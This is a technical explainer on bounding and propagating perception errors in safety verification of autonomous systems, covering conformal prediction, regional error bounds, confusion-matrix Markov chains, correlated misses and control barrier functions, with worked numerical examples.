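A stretch of road, such as the mouth of a tunnel, might appear in one picture in 100,000. A calibration set of 1,000 pictures then has a 99% chance of not including it. Two possible worlds could differ only in the errors on this stretch, which are a few centimetres in the first world and spread evenly from −100 m to 100 m in the second. To contain 95% of these errors in the second world, a method's ranges there must be at least 190 m long on average. But in 99% of cases the calibration data are the same in both worlds, so the method's ranges for this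 stretch must be almost as long in the first world too.

The figure of 100 m was arbitrary, and the second world's errors could be as large as we like. If the states are continuous, every state lies within some stretch rare enough for the argument to work. The method must therefore give an infinite range at least 95% of the time at almost every state. It could meet the requirement without any data by giving an infinite range 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise.

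The proof doesn't apply to states that recur exactly, such as "scanner model B", because the engineer can collect enough cases of each. It also doesn't apply if an assumption about how errors vary rules out the second world. For example, Dean and colleagues' limit on how fast the error grows with distance would exclude errors of 100 m next to errors of a few centimetres. Lei and Wasserman prove that under smoothness conditions their method approaches conditional coverage as the dataset grows, though it guarantees less for a finite dataset.

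Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the bound should hold 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to meet it is to use a bound that fails in at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if every failure falls in one such group, the failure rate there is at most 5%. In the example with corners, this 99.5% bound is 0.57 m, which is right for corners but nearly six times too wide for straights.

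They proved that essentially no method can do better, because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of. With continuous states, no two calibration cases share a state, so the data can't rule out that the state alone determines whether the bound fails. If it does, the states where the bound fails form a group in which it always fails.

The result changes if the requirement covers only simple groups, such as the states within some distance of a given state. Barber and colleagues calculate a bound for every such group and use the largest bound among the groups that contain the current state. If there is enough data for the number of state variables, the resulting ranges are nearly as short as any symmetric ranges around the same predictions can be. However, the calculation may be too slow to carry out.

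### Separate bounds for each group

The simplest achievable guarantee uses groups that the engineer chooses in advance. For example, the engineer ranks the errors on corners separately from the errors on straights. Vovk proves that each bound then holds with the stated probability within its group. Lei and Wasserman do the same with small cells of the state space.

| Method | Bound on straights | Bound at corners | Coverage on straights | Coverage at corners |
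|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 95% bound | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 100% | 50% |
| One 99.5% bound | 0.57 m | 0.57 m | 100% | 95% |
| A 95% bound for each group | 0.095 m | 0.57 m | 95% | 95% |

Each group needs at least 19 calibration cases for a finite 95% bound. Coverage can still vary within a group, so if the group of corners includes a few hairpins, the bound may fail at most of the hairpins.

Groups can also depend on the true answer. For a diagnostic model, an engineer can guarantee separate limits on the failure rate for patients with and without the disease. A new patient's true answer is unknown, so the method compares each possible answer with the calibration cases for which that answer was right.

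Another approach is to divide each error by an estimate of its spread before ranking. If a network outputs a spread of 0.05 m on straights and 0.25 m at corners, and 95% of calibration errors are at most 2.2 times the output spread, the bounds are 0.11 m on straights and 0.55 m at corners. The engineer doesn't have to define any groups, and the bound can vary smoothly with the state.

These normalised scores guarantee coverage only on average. If the network reports an overconfident spread of 0.05 m everywhere, dividing by that constant leaves the bound at 0.3 m, with 50% coverage at corners. The calibration data ensure that the bound holds 95% of the time overall, but how well it fits each state depends on the reported spread. An engineer who wants a bound that varies with the state and has guaranteed coverage in each group can rank the normalised errors within each group.

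### Overlapping groups and changes in the mix

Ranking within groups works only if the groups don't overlap. A wet corner belongs both to "corners" and to "rain", and it isn't obvious which ranking to use. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by rewriting the requirement. Let $C$ be 1 if the bound holds and 0 if it fails. Coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every state if and only if

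$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(C - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0$$

for every function $f$ that gives weights to states. This is impossible to achieve for all $f$, so they require it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is average coverage. If it contains a function for each group, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the result is coverage in every group, whether or not the groups overlap.

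The method fits the bound by minimising a penalty. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.95 for each metre by which an error exceeds the bound and 0.05 for each metre by which it falls below. Raising the bound slightly for all corners lowers the penalty by 0.95 per metre for each corner error above the bound and raises it by 0.05 per metre for each one below. At the minimum these changes cancel, so 5% of corner errors are above the bound. The same holds for rain, because the fit can raise or lower the bound for each group.

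The fit also has to include the new case, whose error is still unknown. The method tries every possible value of that error, refits with each one, and keeps the values that fall within the resulting bound. This treats the new case exactly like the calibration cases, as the rank argument requires.

For a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and continuous errors, coverage in each group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and at most

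$$1 - \alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(G)},$$

where $P(G)$ is the group's share of all cases. With five groups and 1,999 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of cases is between 95% and 97.5%. The guarantee doesn't extend to overlaps, so wet corners need a function of their own if they matter.

The functions can also represent changes in how often the system meets each state. If the class includes straights and corners, the bound holds 95% of the time for any mix of the two. A single bound of 0.3 m would hold only 75% of the time on a route that is half corners. The 95% guarantee assumes that only the frequency of the states changes, not the errors at any given state.

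Gibbs and colleagues tested the method by predicting rates of violent crime in a dataset of communities, with a target coverage of 90%. Split conformal prediction reached the target only on average. The new method also reached it when the researchers weighted communities by their share of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. For a richer class of functions, where exact coverage is impossible, the method estimates the shortfall. It correctly estimated that its ranges would miss the true rate too often in communities with many older people.

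The engineer has to know which changes to prepare for. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that these changes are typically unknown, and reports that the ranges were much wider than necessary in practice. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) widens the class to include weights that depend on the true answer as well as the state, but the engineer still has to choose the class.

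### From single estimates to whole runs

These guarantees each cover one estimate at a time, but a safety proof needs bounds that hold throughout a run. Successive errors in a run depend on each other, so the engineer can't rank them as if they were separate cases. But whole runs are exchangeable if they have independent starting points and use the same controller.

One option is to calculate an error bound for each time step across all the runs. For a run of 90 steps and a total failure probability of 5%, each step can fail in only 0.056% of runs, and a finite bound requires at least 1,799 runs. Cleaveland and colleagues (2024) developed a method that needs fewer runs. It gives each time step a weight and ranks each run by its largest weighted error. This works well if the error depends on the time since the start. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification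 of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses regions of the state space instead, because a camera's error usually depends more on where the car is than on how long it has been driving.

Their procedure, with a refinement that Geng and colleagues added in December 2025, is as follows:

1. Use some of the recorded runs to divide the state space into $M$ regions.
2. In each of the remaining runs, find the largest error in each region. A run with errors of 0.02 m and 0.04 m on the straight and 0.31 m and 0.22 m at the corner contributes 0.04 m and 0.31 m.
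3. Give each region $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the failure probability, so that the shares add up to $\alpha$.
4. Rank the largest errors for region $i$ and use the rank formula with $\alpha_i$ to get its bound, $\eta_i$.
5. Compute the reachable sets, allowing any error up to $\eta_i$ whenever the state is in region $i$.

The bound for region $i$ fails at some point in a run with probability at most $\alpha_i$. The probability that at least one bound fails is therefore at most the sum of the $\alpha_i$, which is $\alpha$. If no bound fails, the system stays inside the reachable sets. The calculation follows the true state, so the car doesn't need to know which region it is in.

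Each extra region makes the bounds more demanding. A finite bound needs at least $1/\alpha_i - 1$ runs through the region. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and equal shares, this is $20M - 1$:

| Regions | Share of failure probability per region | Minimum runs through each region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 39 |
| 7 | 0.71% | 139 |
| 9 | 0.56% | 179 |

If every run passes through all seven regions, 139 runs are enough. If only one run in ten visits a certain region, getting enough data for that region takes about 1,390 runs. With the minimum number of runs, the bound is the largest recorded error, so a single unusual run can determine it. With 1,500 runs, the bound is the tenth-largest error.

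Geng and colleagues introduced unequal shares of the allowed failure probability, which can tighten some bounds without more data. Suppose a total of 5% is split equally between two regions, straights and corners. Keeping the same total but reducing the share for straights from 2.5% to 1% might raise their bound from 0.10 m to 0.11 m, while increasing the share for corners to 4% might lower theirs from 0.55 m to 0.48 m.

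A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries and the shares. It starts with 1,000 random divisions of the state space, keeps the better half, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats this 100 times. A division scores well if the bounds are small in the regions that the system visits often, particularly early in the run, because early errors have more time to accumulate. The runs used for this choice can't also be used to set the bounds, just as in a search for the worst cell.

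### Mountain Car

Both papers tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One network estimates the car's position from a picture, and a second sets the thrust. Waite and colleagues gave the controller the true speed, because a single picture doesn't show it. They blurred the pictures in a way the training data didn't include, so the errors varied greatly with position.

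Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. They measured the result by adding the widths of the reachable sets over all steps. Smaller sets make it easier to prove that the car avoids unsafe states.

| Method | Total size | Largest size at one step | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
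| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 h | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100 h | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 h | 95.4% |
| 5 regions | 5.141 | 0.163 | 131 h | 94.7% |
| 6 regions | 4.933 | 0.154 | 159 h | 94.7% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 h | 95.2% |
| Time-based, best of four | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 h | 94.2% |
| Time-based, worst of four | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49 h | 95.3% |

The regional results in the table use equal shares. Unequal shares reduced the total size by up to 4%, except with seven regions, where they made almost no difference.

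Using seven regions gave a total size 21% smaller than the best of the four time-based versions. Using two regions gave a larger total than all four versions, and using three gave a larger total than two of them. The four versions differed only in how many runs they used to choose the weights, yet their results varied by 1.1, about as much as the gap between the best version and the seven-region method. Geng and colleagues report one result for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would remain with a different set of runs. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

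The position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. In the earlier experiments by Waite and colleagues, the largest reachable set measured 0.115 with seven optimised regions and 0.203 with seven equally wide ones. With five equally wide regions it measured 0.520, more than twice its size with four.

Verification also takes longer with more regions. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the program has to follow each part separately with its own error bound, and these branches multiply. The time-based method took only 48 hours because it has no such boundaries.

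The results also cover a narrower range of starting positions than the data. The recorded runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues computed the reachable sets in their comparison only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49. The 200 starting intervals of 0.0001 that Geng and colleagues describe have the same total width, 0.02. The 95% guarantee is an average over all starts, so a failure rate of 5% overall could be as high as 25% within one fifth of them.

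### The racing car

The second test used the simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. The car takes one turn in 50 steps, or five seconds, and the controller always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues used 1,000 runs to choose the regions and another 1,000 to set the bounds. They measured the total area of the reachable sets and the verified clearance, the smallest distance between those sets and a wall. The regional results below use unequal shares.

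| Method | Total area | Verified clearance | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 2.596 m² | 16.55 cm | 226 h | 97.1% |
| 6 regions | 2.485 m² | 20.15 cm | 208 h | 97.5% |
| 8 regions | 2.469 m² | 21.12 cm | 211 h | 97.4% |
| 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 h | 97.5% |
| Time-based, 100 runs for weights | 2.626 m² | 19.29 cm | 253 h | 95.6% |
| Time-based, 200 runs for weights | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 196 h | 94.6% |
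| Time-based, 300 runs for weights | 2.479 m² | 19.99 cm | 198 h | 94.7% |

Using nine regions reduced the area by only 0.5% compared with the best time-based result, and increased the clearance by about a centimetre. The difference is probably so small because the car drives round a single corner at a fixed throttle, so the time step almost determines its position, and a bound for each step is nearly a bound for each place. In Mountain Car, by contrast, the car rolls back and forth and passes the same position at different times.

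The regional bounds held in about 97% of test runs, more than the required 95%, so they were wider than necessary. Adding up the shares of runs that exceed the bound in each region assumes the worst case, in which no run exceeds the bounds in two regions. In practice, a run with a bad estimate in one region may well have one in the next region too, and counting such runs twice makes the bounds too wide.

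The verification program's limit on the number of branches affected the area much more than the choice between regions and time steps. The controller's sudden switches between left and right also create branches, and the program merges similar ones when the number exceeds the limit. With nine regions and a limit of 25 branches, verification took 49 hours and gave an area of 3.885 m² and a clearance of 9 cm. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours, the area was 2.614 m², and the clearance was already 20.95 cm. Raising the limit to 300, as in the table, reduced the area to 2.456 m², and this reduction was twelve times the difference between the two methods.

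### When the controller changes

The guarantee covers only the controller that produced the calibration runs, and Waite and colleagues leave the use of data from other controllers to future work. The main reason to measure errors by region is to improve the controller, but the guarantee would not carry over to the improved version.

Suppose an engineer finds a large error bound at the corner and makes the car slow down there, so that it spends twelve steps in the corner instead of three. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error above the bound, the bound now fails in 11% of runs instead of 3%, although the camera and the road are the same. New runs with the slower controller will give a larger bound, which may prompt another redesign, with no guarantee that the bound and the controller will eventually stop changing.

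The safest remedy is to fix the design, record new runs with it, calculate new bounds and verify it again. If verification fails, the next attempt also needs new runs, and the allowed failure probability has to be divided among the attempts. Otherwise, an engineer who keeps trying may eventually pass a design only because its calibration runs happened to contain few large errors. Allowing each of ten attempts a 0.5% failure probability preserves an overall guarantee of 95%. But with seven regions, each attempt then needs at least 1,399 runs through every region instead of 139.

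A small redesign may not need new runs. As in Foster and colleagues' bound for imitators, the failure probability rises by at most the share of runs in which the two controllers ever disagree. If the new controller would have acted differently at some point in 2% of the old controller's runs, the failure probability rises from 5% to at most 7%. The engineer can estimate the 2% by feeding fresh recordings of the old controller's runs to the new controller, without letting it drive. This works for a fallback that rarely intervenes, but not for a controller that steers slightly differently at every step.

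Another option is to reweight the old data. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes how Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction in 2019 to cases where the mix of states changes but the errors at each state don't. If corners go from 10% of pictures to 50%, each corner error counts five times as much as before, and each error on a straight counts a little over half as much. In the earlier example, the 95% bound rises from 0.3 m to 0.54 m.

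Reweighting is much harder for whole runs. A run's weight is its probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one, which means multiplying the ratios for every step. If each of 50 actions is 1.1 times as likely under the new controller, the run gets a weight of about 117, so a few runs can dominate the result. If both controllers are deterministic and always steer slightly differently, none of the old runs could have happened under the new one.

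The engineer could instead reweight single estimates, using either Gibbs and colleagues' method or Tibshirani's, and divide the failure probability among the steps. For 50 steps, each bound may fail only 0.1% of the time, so calibration needs at least 999 measured errors even without reweighting. The error at a given state must also not depend on how the car got there, and the final bounds must come from data that did not guide the redesign.

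A bound that holds at every state in a region doesn't depend on how often the system visits each state or how long it stays there. Dean and Recht obtain such a bound by sampling the region evenly, and Dean and colleagues obtain one by assuming a limit on how fast the error can change. An engineer can redesign the controller without recalibrating, provided the smoothness assumption is right and the new controller keeps the system inside the region.

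## Misclassification rates by state and the probability of system failure

Some components output a category instead of a number. A detector that outputs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" is either right or wrong, so its error has no size to bound. Its error profile instead gives the probability of each possible output at each state.

A confusion matrix has a row for each true category, showing how often the component outputs each category in that case. Developers usually calculate one matrix for a whole test set. If they calculate a separate matrix for each state, or for each range of distances, they can use these matrices to calculate how likely the whole system is to fail.

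Let $C_x(y)$ be the probability that the component outputs $y$ in state $x$. The controller $h$ and the dynamics $f$ then take the system to the state $f(x, h(y))$, so the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$P(x' \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,f(x,h(y)) = x'} C_x(y).$$

A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. A model checker is a program that can calculate the probability that such a chain ever reaches an unsafe state. The chain leaves out the camera and the network, so the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation, but positions and speeds must be divided into a finite number of cells. The calculation also covers how often the system visits each state and how much harm an error there causes, which are two of the three factors in the sum for expected harm.

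### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and its detector runs four times, twice from far away and twice from nearby. It misses the pedestrian 40% of the time from far away and 10% from nearby. Each detection makes the car brake for one step, and the car needs two such steps to stop in time. The state is the number of runs and the number of detections so far.

| After | No detections | One detection | Two or more |
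|---|---|---|---|
| First far look | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second far look | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| First near look | 1.6% | 19.2% | 79.2% |
| Second near look | 0.16% | 3.36% | 96.48% |

Each row is calculated from the one above. For example, the 19.2% combines cars that had no detections and now make one (16% × 0.9) with cars that had one detection and now miss (48% × 0.1). The car fails to stop in 0.16% + 3.36% = 3.5% of approaches.

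If half the test pictures are from the far band, the average miss rate is 25%, and using that rate for all four looks gives an estimated failure probability of 5.1%. If only a tenth of the pictures are from the far band, the average falls to 13% and the estimate to 0.8%.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera picture. They grouped these estimates into five positions and three headings, and measured the confusion matrices on 11,108 pictures. This is the matrix for the heading:

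| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35° away from it. The model checker PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to calculate a failure probability over 30 steps.

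The probabilities for the first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published matrices and control rules. An aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns it right with a probability of 27%, usually because the network has misclassified it as heading left. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right, and a second right turn would take it past 35°. The controller makes that turn 3.7% of the time, so the probability of this failure is about 1.0%. The probability of failure from two left turns is about 0.0005%. Adding training pictures of aircraft heading right would therefore probably help much more than adding pictures of aircraft heading left.

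Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check that uses the network's internal activations to reject pictures the network is likely to misclassify. The check accepted 82.1% of the pictures, and accuracy on the heading rose from 70% to 76% on the accepted pictures. This six-point gain lowers the probability of failure in the first two steps from 1.0% to 0.4%. The most important error, reporting "left" when the aircraft is heading right, fell from 10.7% to 4.8%.

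The matrices are estimates from a sample. The 0% in the table comes from 2,101 pictures, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but could only reach a horizon of four steps within a two-hour limit. They left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and they treated errors in position and heading as independent, although both come from the same picture.

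### Mistakes that make no difference

Some misclassifications don't change what the system does. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a general algorithm for building the Markov chain and applies it to a car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting. When a pedestrian is present, the detector outputs "pedestrian" in 10 cases out of 15, "other object" in 2 and "empty" in 3. The car slows down for both objects and pedestrians, so confusing the two is harmless until the last step.

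A car that starts at the top speed has to slow down at every step to stop in the right place. This requires the detector to output either "pedestrian" or "other object" nine times, followed by a correct "pedestrian". The probability of this is $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895 instead of 0.0895.) Making the detector report pedestrians more readily makes the car more likely to stop for them, but also more likely to stop when nobody is there.

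*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) uses confusion matrices that depend on distance. They were computed by testing a standard detector, YOLOv3, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The matrices classify each distance band by whether it contains any pedestrian, instead of classifying each object. If two pedestrians are waiting and the detector finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds both 81% of the time but at least one 99% of the time. The relevant figure is 99%, because the car stops whether the detector finds one pedestrian or both. The analysis was less pessimistic with these matrices than with ordinary ones.

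### Choosing a controller to meet a target

The same calculation can help to design the controller. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present a method called DeepDECS, which works as follows:

1. Apply several run-time checks to a test set, and measure a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. Two checks give four matrices. One of their checks is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and another is whether small changes to the input leave the output unchanged.
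2. Add these matrices to a Markov chain that describes the system with perfect perception.
3. Search for the probabilities with which the controller should choose each action, so that the system meets its requirements.

The running example is a robot that shares a space with another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether moving on would cause a collision, and the robot either moves or waits. The probability that the robot finishes its journey without a collision must be at least 90%, and the method searches for the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

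An example with invented numbers shows how the checks help. Suppose the network reports a clear path at all ten waypoints. The checks pass 80% of the time, and moving then causes a collision in 0.5% of cases. When the checks fail, moving causes a collision in 5% of cases. If the robot waits instead, it takes a new picture and tries again.

| What the robot does when the checks fail | Journeys without a collision | Average number of waits |
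|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 86.8% | 0 |
| Waits half the time | 90.4% | 1.1 |
| Always waits | 95.1% | 2.5 |

The robot meets the 90% requirement most efficiently by waiting about half the time, so the method searches for probabilities as well as fixed rules. Calinescu and colleagues tested it in simulation on the robot and on a system that keeps drivers attentive in partly automated cars. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to let a running system update its estimates of the network's uncertainty and compute a new controller.

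### Ranges instead of single rates

A failure probability calculated from estimated rates can be too low because the sample happened to contain unusually few errors, or because the rate varies within a cell. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each detection rate with a range that allows for both. They first calculate a confidence interval for the average rate in each cell, which here is a band of distances. With ten bands, each interval needs 99.5% confidence to give 95% confidence in all ten together. They then fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance, and widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the band.

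Narrower bands need less extra margin to cover changes in the detection rate within each band, but they contain fewer pictures, so their confidence intervals are wider. In the artificial test case, the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m. A single band for this stretch needs an extra margin of 24 percentage points on each side, while a 1 m band in the middle needs only about 2.5.

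Given ranges for the rates, the model checker calculates the lowest and highest failure probabilities that rates within those ranges can produce. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true failure probability lies between these limits with the chosen confidence, provided the fitted curve doesn't underestimate how much the detection rate varies within a band.

They tested this on emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, with YOLO11 as the detector. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran 500 braking tests from 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true crash probability was probably between 62% and 70%. Their calculated range contained this whole interval at every band width they tried. Without the widening step, the range was right only for narrow bands. Single estimated rates, as in the work of Badithela and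 colleagues, never gave a range that contained the true value.

The confidence intervals treat all 181,000 results as independent, but the results come from only 500 approaches, or about 362 per approach. The ranges don't fully address this weakness in the data.

### When misses come in runs

All these calculations multiply the probabilities of successive errors. This is right only if, in a given state, an error in one frame doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. If errors are independent in this way, a detector that misses 10% of frames misses five in a row once in 100,000 times. If the misses are fully correlated, so that it misses either all five frames or none, it misses five in a row 10% of the time. The table also shows two cases in between, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the previous frame.

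| Chance of a miss after a miss | Chance of missing five given frames |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 10% |

Independence between errors in successive frames is implausible for a camera that takes 30 nearly identical pictures a second. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a camera system that warns of roadworks. Its warnings started a median of 39 frames, or 1.3 seconds, off the correct time, so in half the cases its output was wrong for at least 39 frames in a row. Deliberate smoothing of the output and vague boundaries between zones caused some of this error. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor that predicts an object detector's errors, gives weaker evidence. When set to catch 95% of errors, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 83% using one frame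 and 77% using several, so earlier frames seem to contain a little information about the present error.

In the braking example, the failure probability is 3.5% if misses are independent and 4% if the two looks in each band always agree. It rises to 10% if the detector also misses from far away every pedestrian that it will miss nearby. For the aircraft, the calculation multiplied 27% by 3.7% to get 1.0%, but the probability could be as high as 3.7% if the same glare causes both wrong turns. In the run-time check, three rejections in a row have a probability of 0.6% if the pictures are independent, but the probability would be higher if a dirty lens spoiled every picture.

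Correlation between errors raises the failure probability when failure takes several errors, but lowers it when one error is enough. The car at the crossing needed ten suitable outputs in a row, which had a probability of 9%. If the detector gave the same output at every step, the car would stop correctly 67% of the time.

An engineer can check for correlation by comparing the miss rate just after a miss with the overall miss rate in the same distance band. If the rate is 60% just after a miss and 10% overall, the misses aren't independent. The comparison has to stay within a band because misses cluster at long range even if they are independent at each distance.

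One remedy is to add the cause of the correlation to the state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate probability model for each environmental condition. Suppose glare affects a tenth of approaches from start to finish, and the detector misses 91% of frames in glare and 1% otherwise. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing five frames in a row is 0.1 × 0.91⁵, or 6.2%. If the cause is unknown, the previous output can serve as an extra state variable, though this doubles the number of matrices and captures only short-term correlation.

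Probability ranges can help too, but only if they contain the miss rate given everything that has happened so far. If that rate never exceeds 50%, the chance of five misses in a row is at most 3.125%, however the errors depend on each other. The ranges of Cleaveland and colleagues are not designed to account for past events, since their proof assumes that the detection probability depends only on the state.

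The third remedy is to count errors per run, as Geng and colleagues do for continuous errors. If none of 1,000 independent approaches contains five misses in a row, the probability that an approach does is at most 0.3%. This bound requires no assumption about how frames within an approach are related but, like theirs, it holds only for the controller used in the test. A Markov chain needs less data and can be recalculated for a new controller, so it is useful to build the chain first and then check its predictions against whole runs, as Cleaveland and colleagues did with 500 braking tests.

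### Which errors matter most

The chain also shows how much each error raises the probability of failure. For every state in the braking example, one can calculate the failure probability after a miss and subtract the failure probability after a detection:

| Look | Added risk from a miss, no detections so far | Added risk from a miss, one detection so far |
|---|---|---|
| First far look | 7.8 points | – |
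| Second far look | 18 points | 1 point |
| First near look | 90 points | 10 points |
| Second near look | 0 points | 100 points |

At the last look, a car with no detections will fail whatever the detector does, so a miss does not change the outcome. A car with one detection will fail only if the detector misses. If we multiply each figure by the probability of reaching that state and add the results within each band, we find that lowering the miss rate by one percentage point reduces the failure probability by about 0.38 points in the near band and about 0.16 points in the far band. However, the far rate has more room to improve. Halving it from 40% to 20% would reduce the failure probability to 1.1%, while halving the near rate from 10% to 5% would reduce it to 1.7%.

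Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, use this kind of calculation to train the component. Their risk function $\rho(s, \epsilon)$ is the expected future cost of making error $\epsilon$ in state $s$, or the average over the worst outcomes if the designer wants to be cautious. They use it in two ways. The first adds the risk to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \lambda\,\rho(s, \epsilon),$$

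where $\lambda$ sets how much the risk counts. The second collects more training data in states where an error adds a lot of risk, using the weight

$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon} \rho(s, \epsilon) - \rho(s, 0).$$

With the added risk term, a network can learn to err in the safer direction. In one test, a network estimated the angle of a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push it back, while an estimate of zero makes it do nothing. An ordinary loss penalizes these two errors equally because they are the same size. Adding the risk term raised the average time before the pendulum fell from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing the examples by weight raised the average from 152 steps to 500.

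The main test used a camera system that detects other aircraft so that an autopilot can avoid them. States with just enough time left to avoid a collision had the highest weights, as in the braking example. Corso and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near collision if neither aircraft reacted. Most of the benefit came from choosing training pictures by weight, which reduced near collisions by 33% compared with sampling them evenly. Adding the risk term brought the reduction to 37%, while the risk term alone helped only slightly.

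The weight doesn't include how often the system reaches each state, so the method may use data on dangerous situations that rarely occur. It also assumes that errors don't depend on earlier time steps, which rules out detectors that combine several frames. Corso and colleagues point out that the method provides no safety guarantee and that the trained system still needs separate validation.

Later work uses the consequences of errors to set requirements and compare components. Cleaveland and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katz and others that turns system-wide safety requirements into accuracy requirements for the perception model. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores detectors on whether they find potentially dangerous objects in time. A detector that found 35% of objects had a safety score of 0.58 there, higher than the 0.47 of one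 that found 50%.

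## Safety margins that follow the estimated error

A controller can also allow for errors while it runs by keeping further from danger when the current estimate may be far off. Engineers often do this with a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the machine carries it out. The filter lets safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action.

### Control barrier functions

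The usual design starts from a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a stationary obstacle, travels at speed $v$, and must stay at least two seconds away at its current speed. Then $h = d - 2v$. If the car is 30 m from the obstacle and travels at 10 m/s, $h$ is 10 m.

The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

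With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, $h$ may fall at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m, at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m, and not at all when it is zero. It therefore never becomes negative. If every safe state has an action that satisfies this condition, $h$ is called a control barrier function.

If the car brakes at $u$ m/s², then $dh/dt = -v + 2u$, and the condition becomes

$$u \ge \frac{v - \alpha h}{2}.$$

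At a speed of 10 m/s and an estimated distance of 30 m, the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². But if the camera has overestimated the distance by 3 m, the true value of $h$ is 7 m and the car must brake at 3.25 m/s² or more.

### A margin for the error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin that grows with the error bound. Write the rate of change of $h$ as $a(x) + b(x)u$, where $a$ is the part that doesn't depend on the action and $b$ is the effect of each unit of action. The filter needs

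$$c(x,u) = a(x) + b(x)u + \alpha h(x) \ge 0$$

at the true state $x$, but it can only calculate $c$ at the estimate $\hat x$. Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $h$ change by at most $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_h$ per unit of distance between states. If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the true value of $c$ can be lower than the calculated one by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of these slopes, with $L_h$ multiplied by $\alpha$ and $L_b$ by the size of the action. The filter is therefore safe if it requires

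$$c(\hat x,u) \ge \varepsilon\,(L_a + \alpha L_h + L_b|u|).$$

In the braking example, only the distance is uncertain. The distance doesn't affect $a$ or $b$, and $h$ changes by one metre for each metre of distance, so the margin is $0.5\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 3$ m, the required braking rises from 2.5 to 3.25 m/s², which is exactly what the car needs if the obstacle is 3 m closer than it appears.

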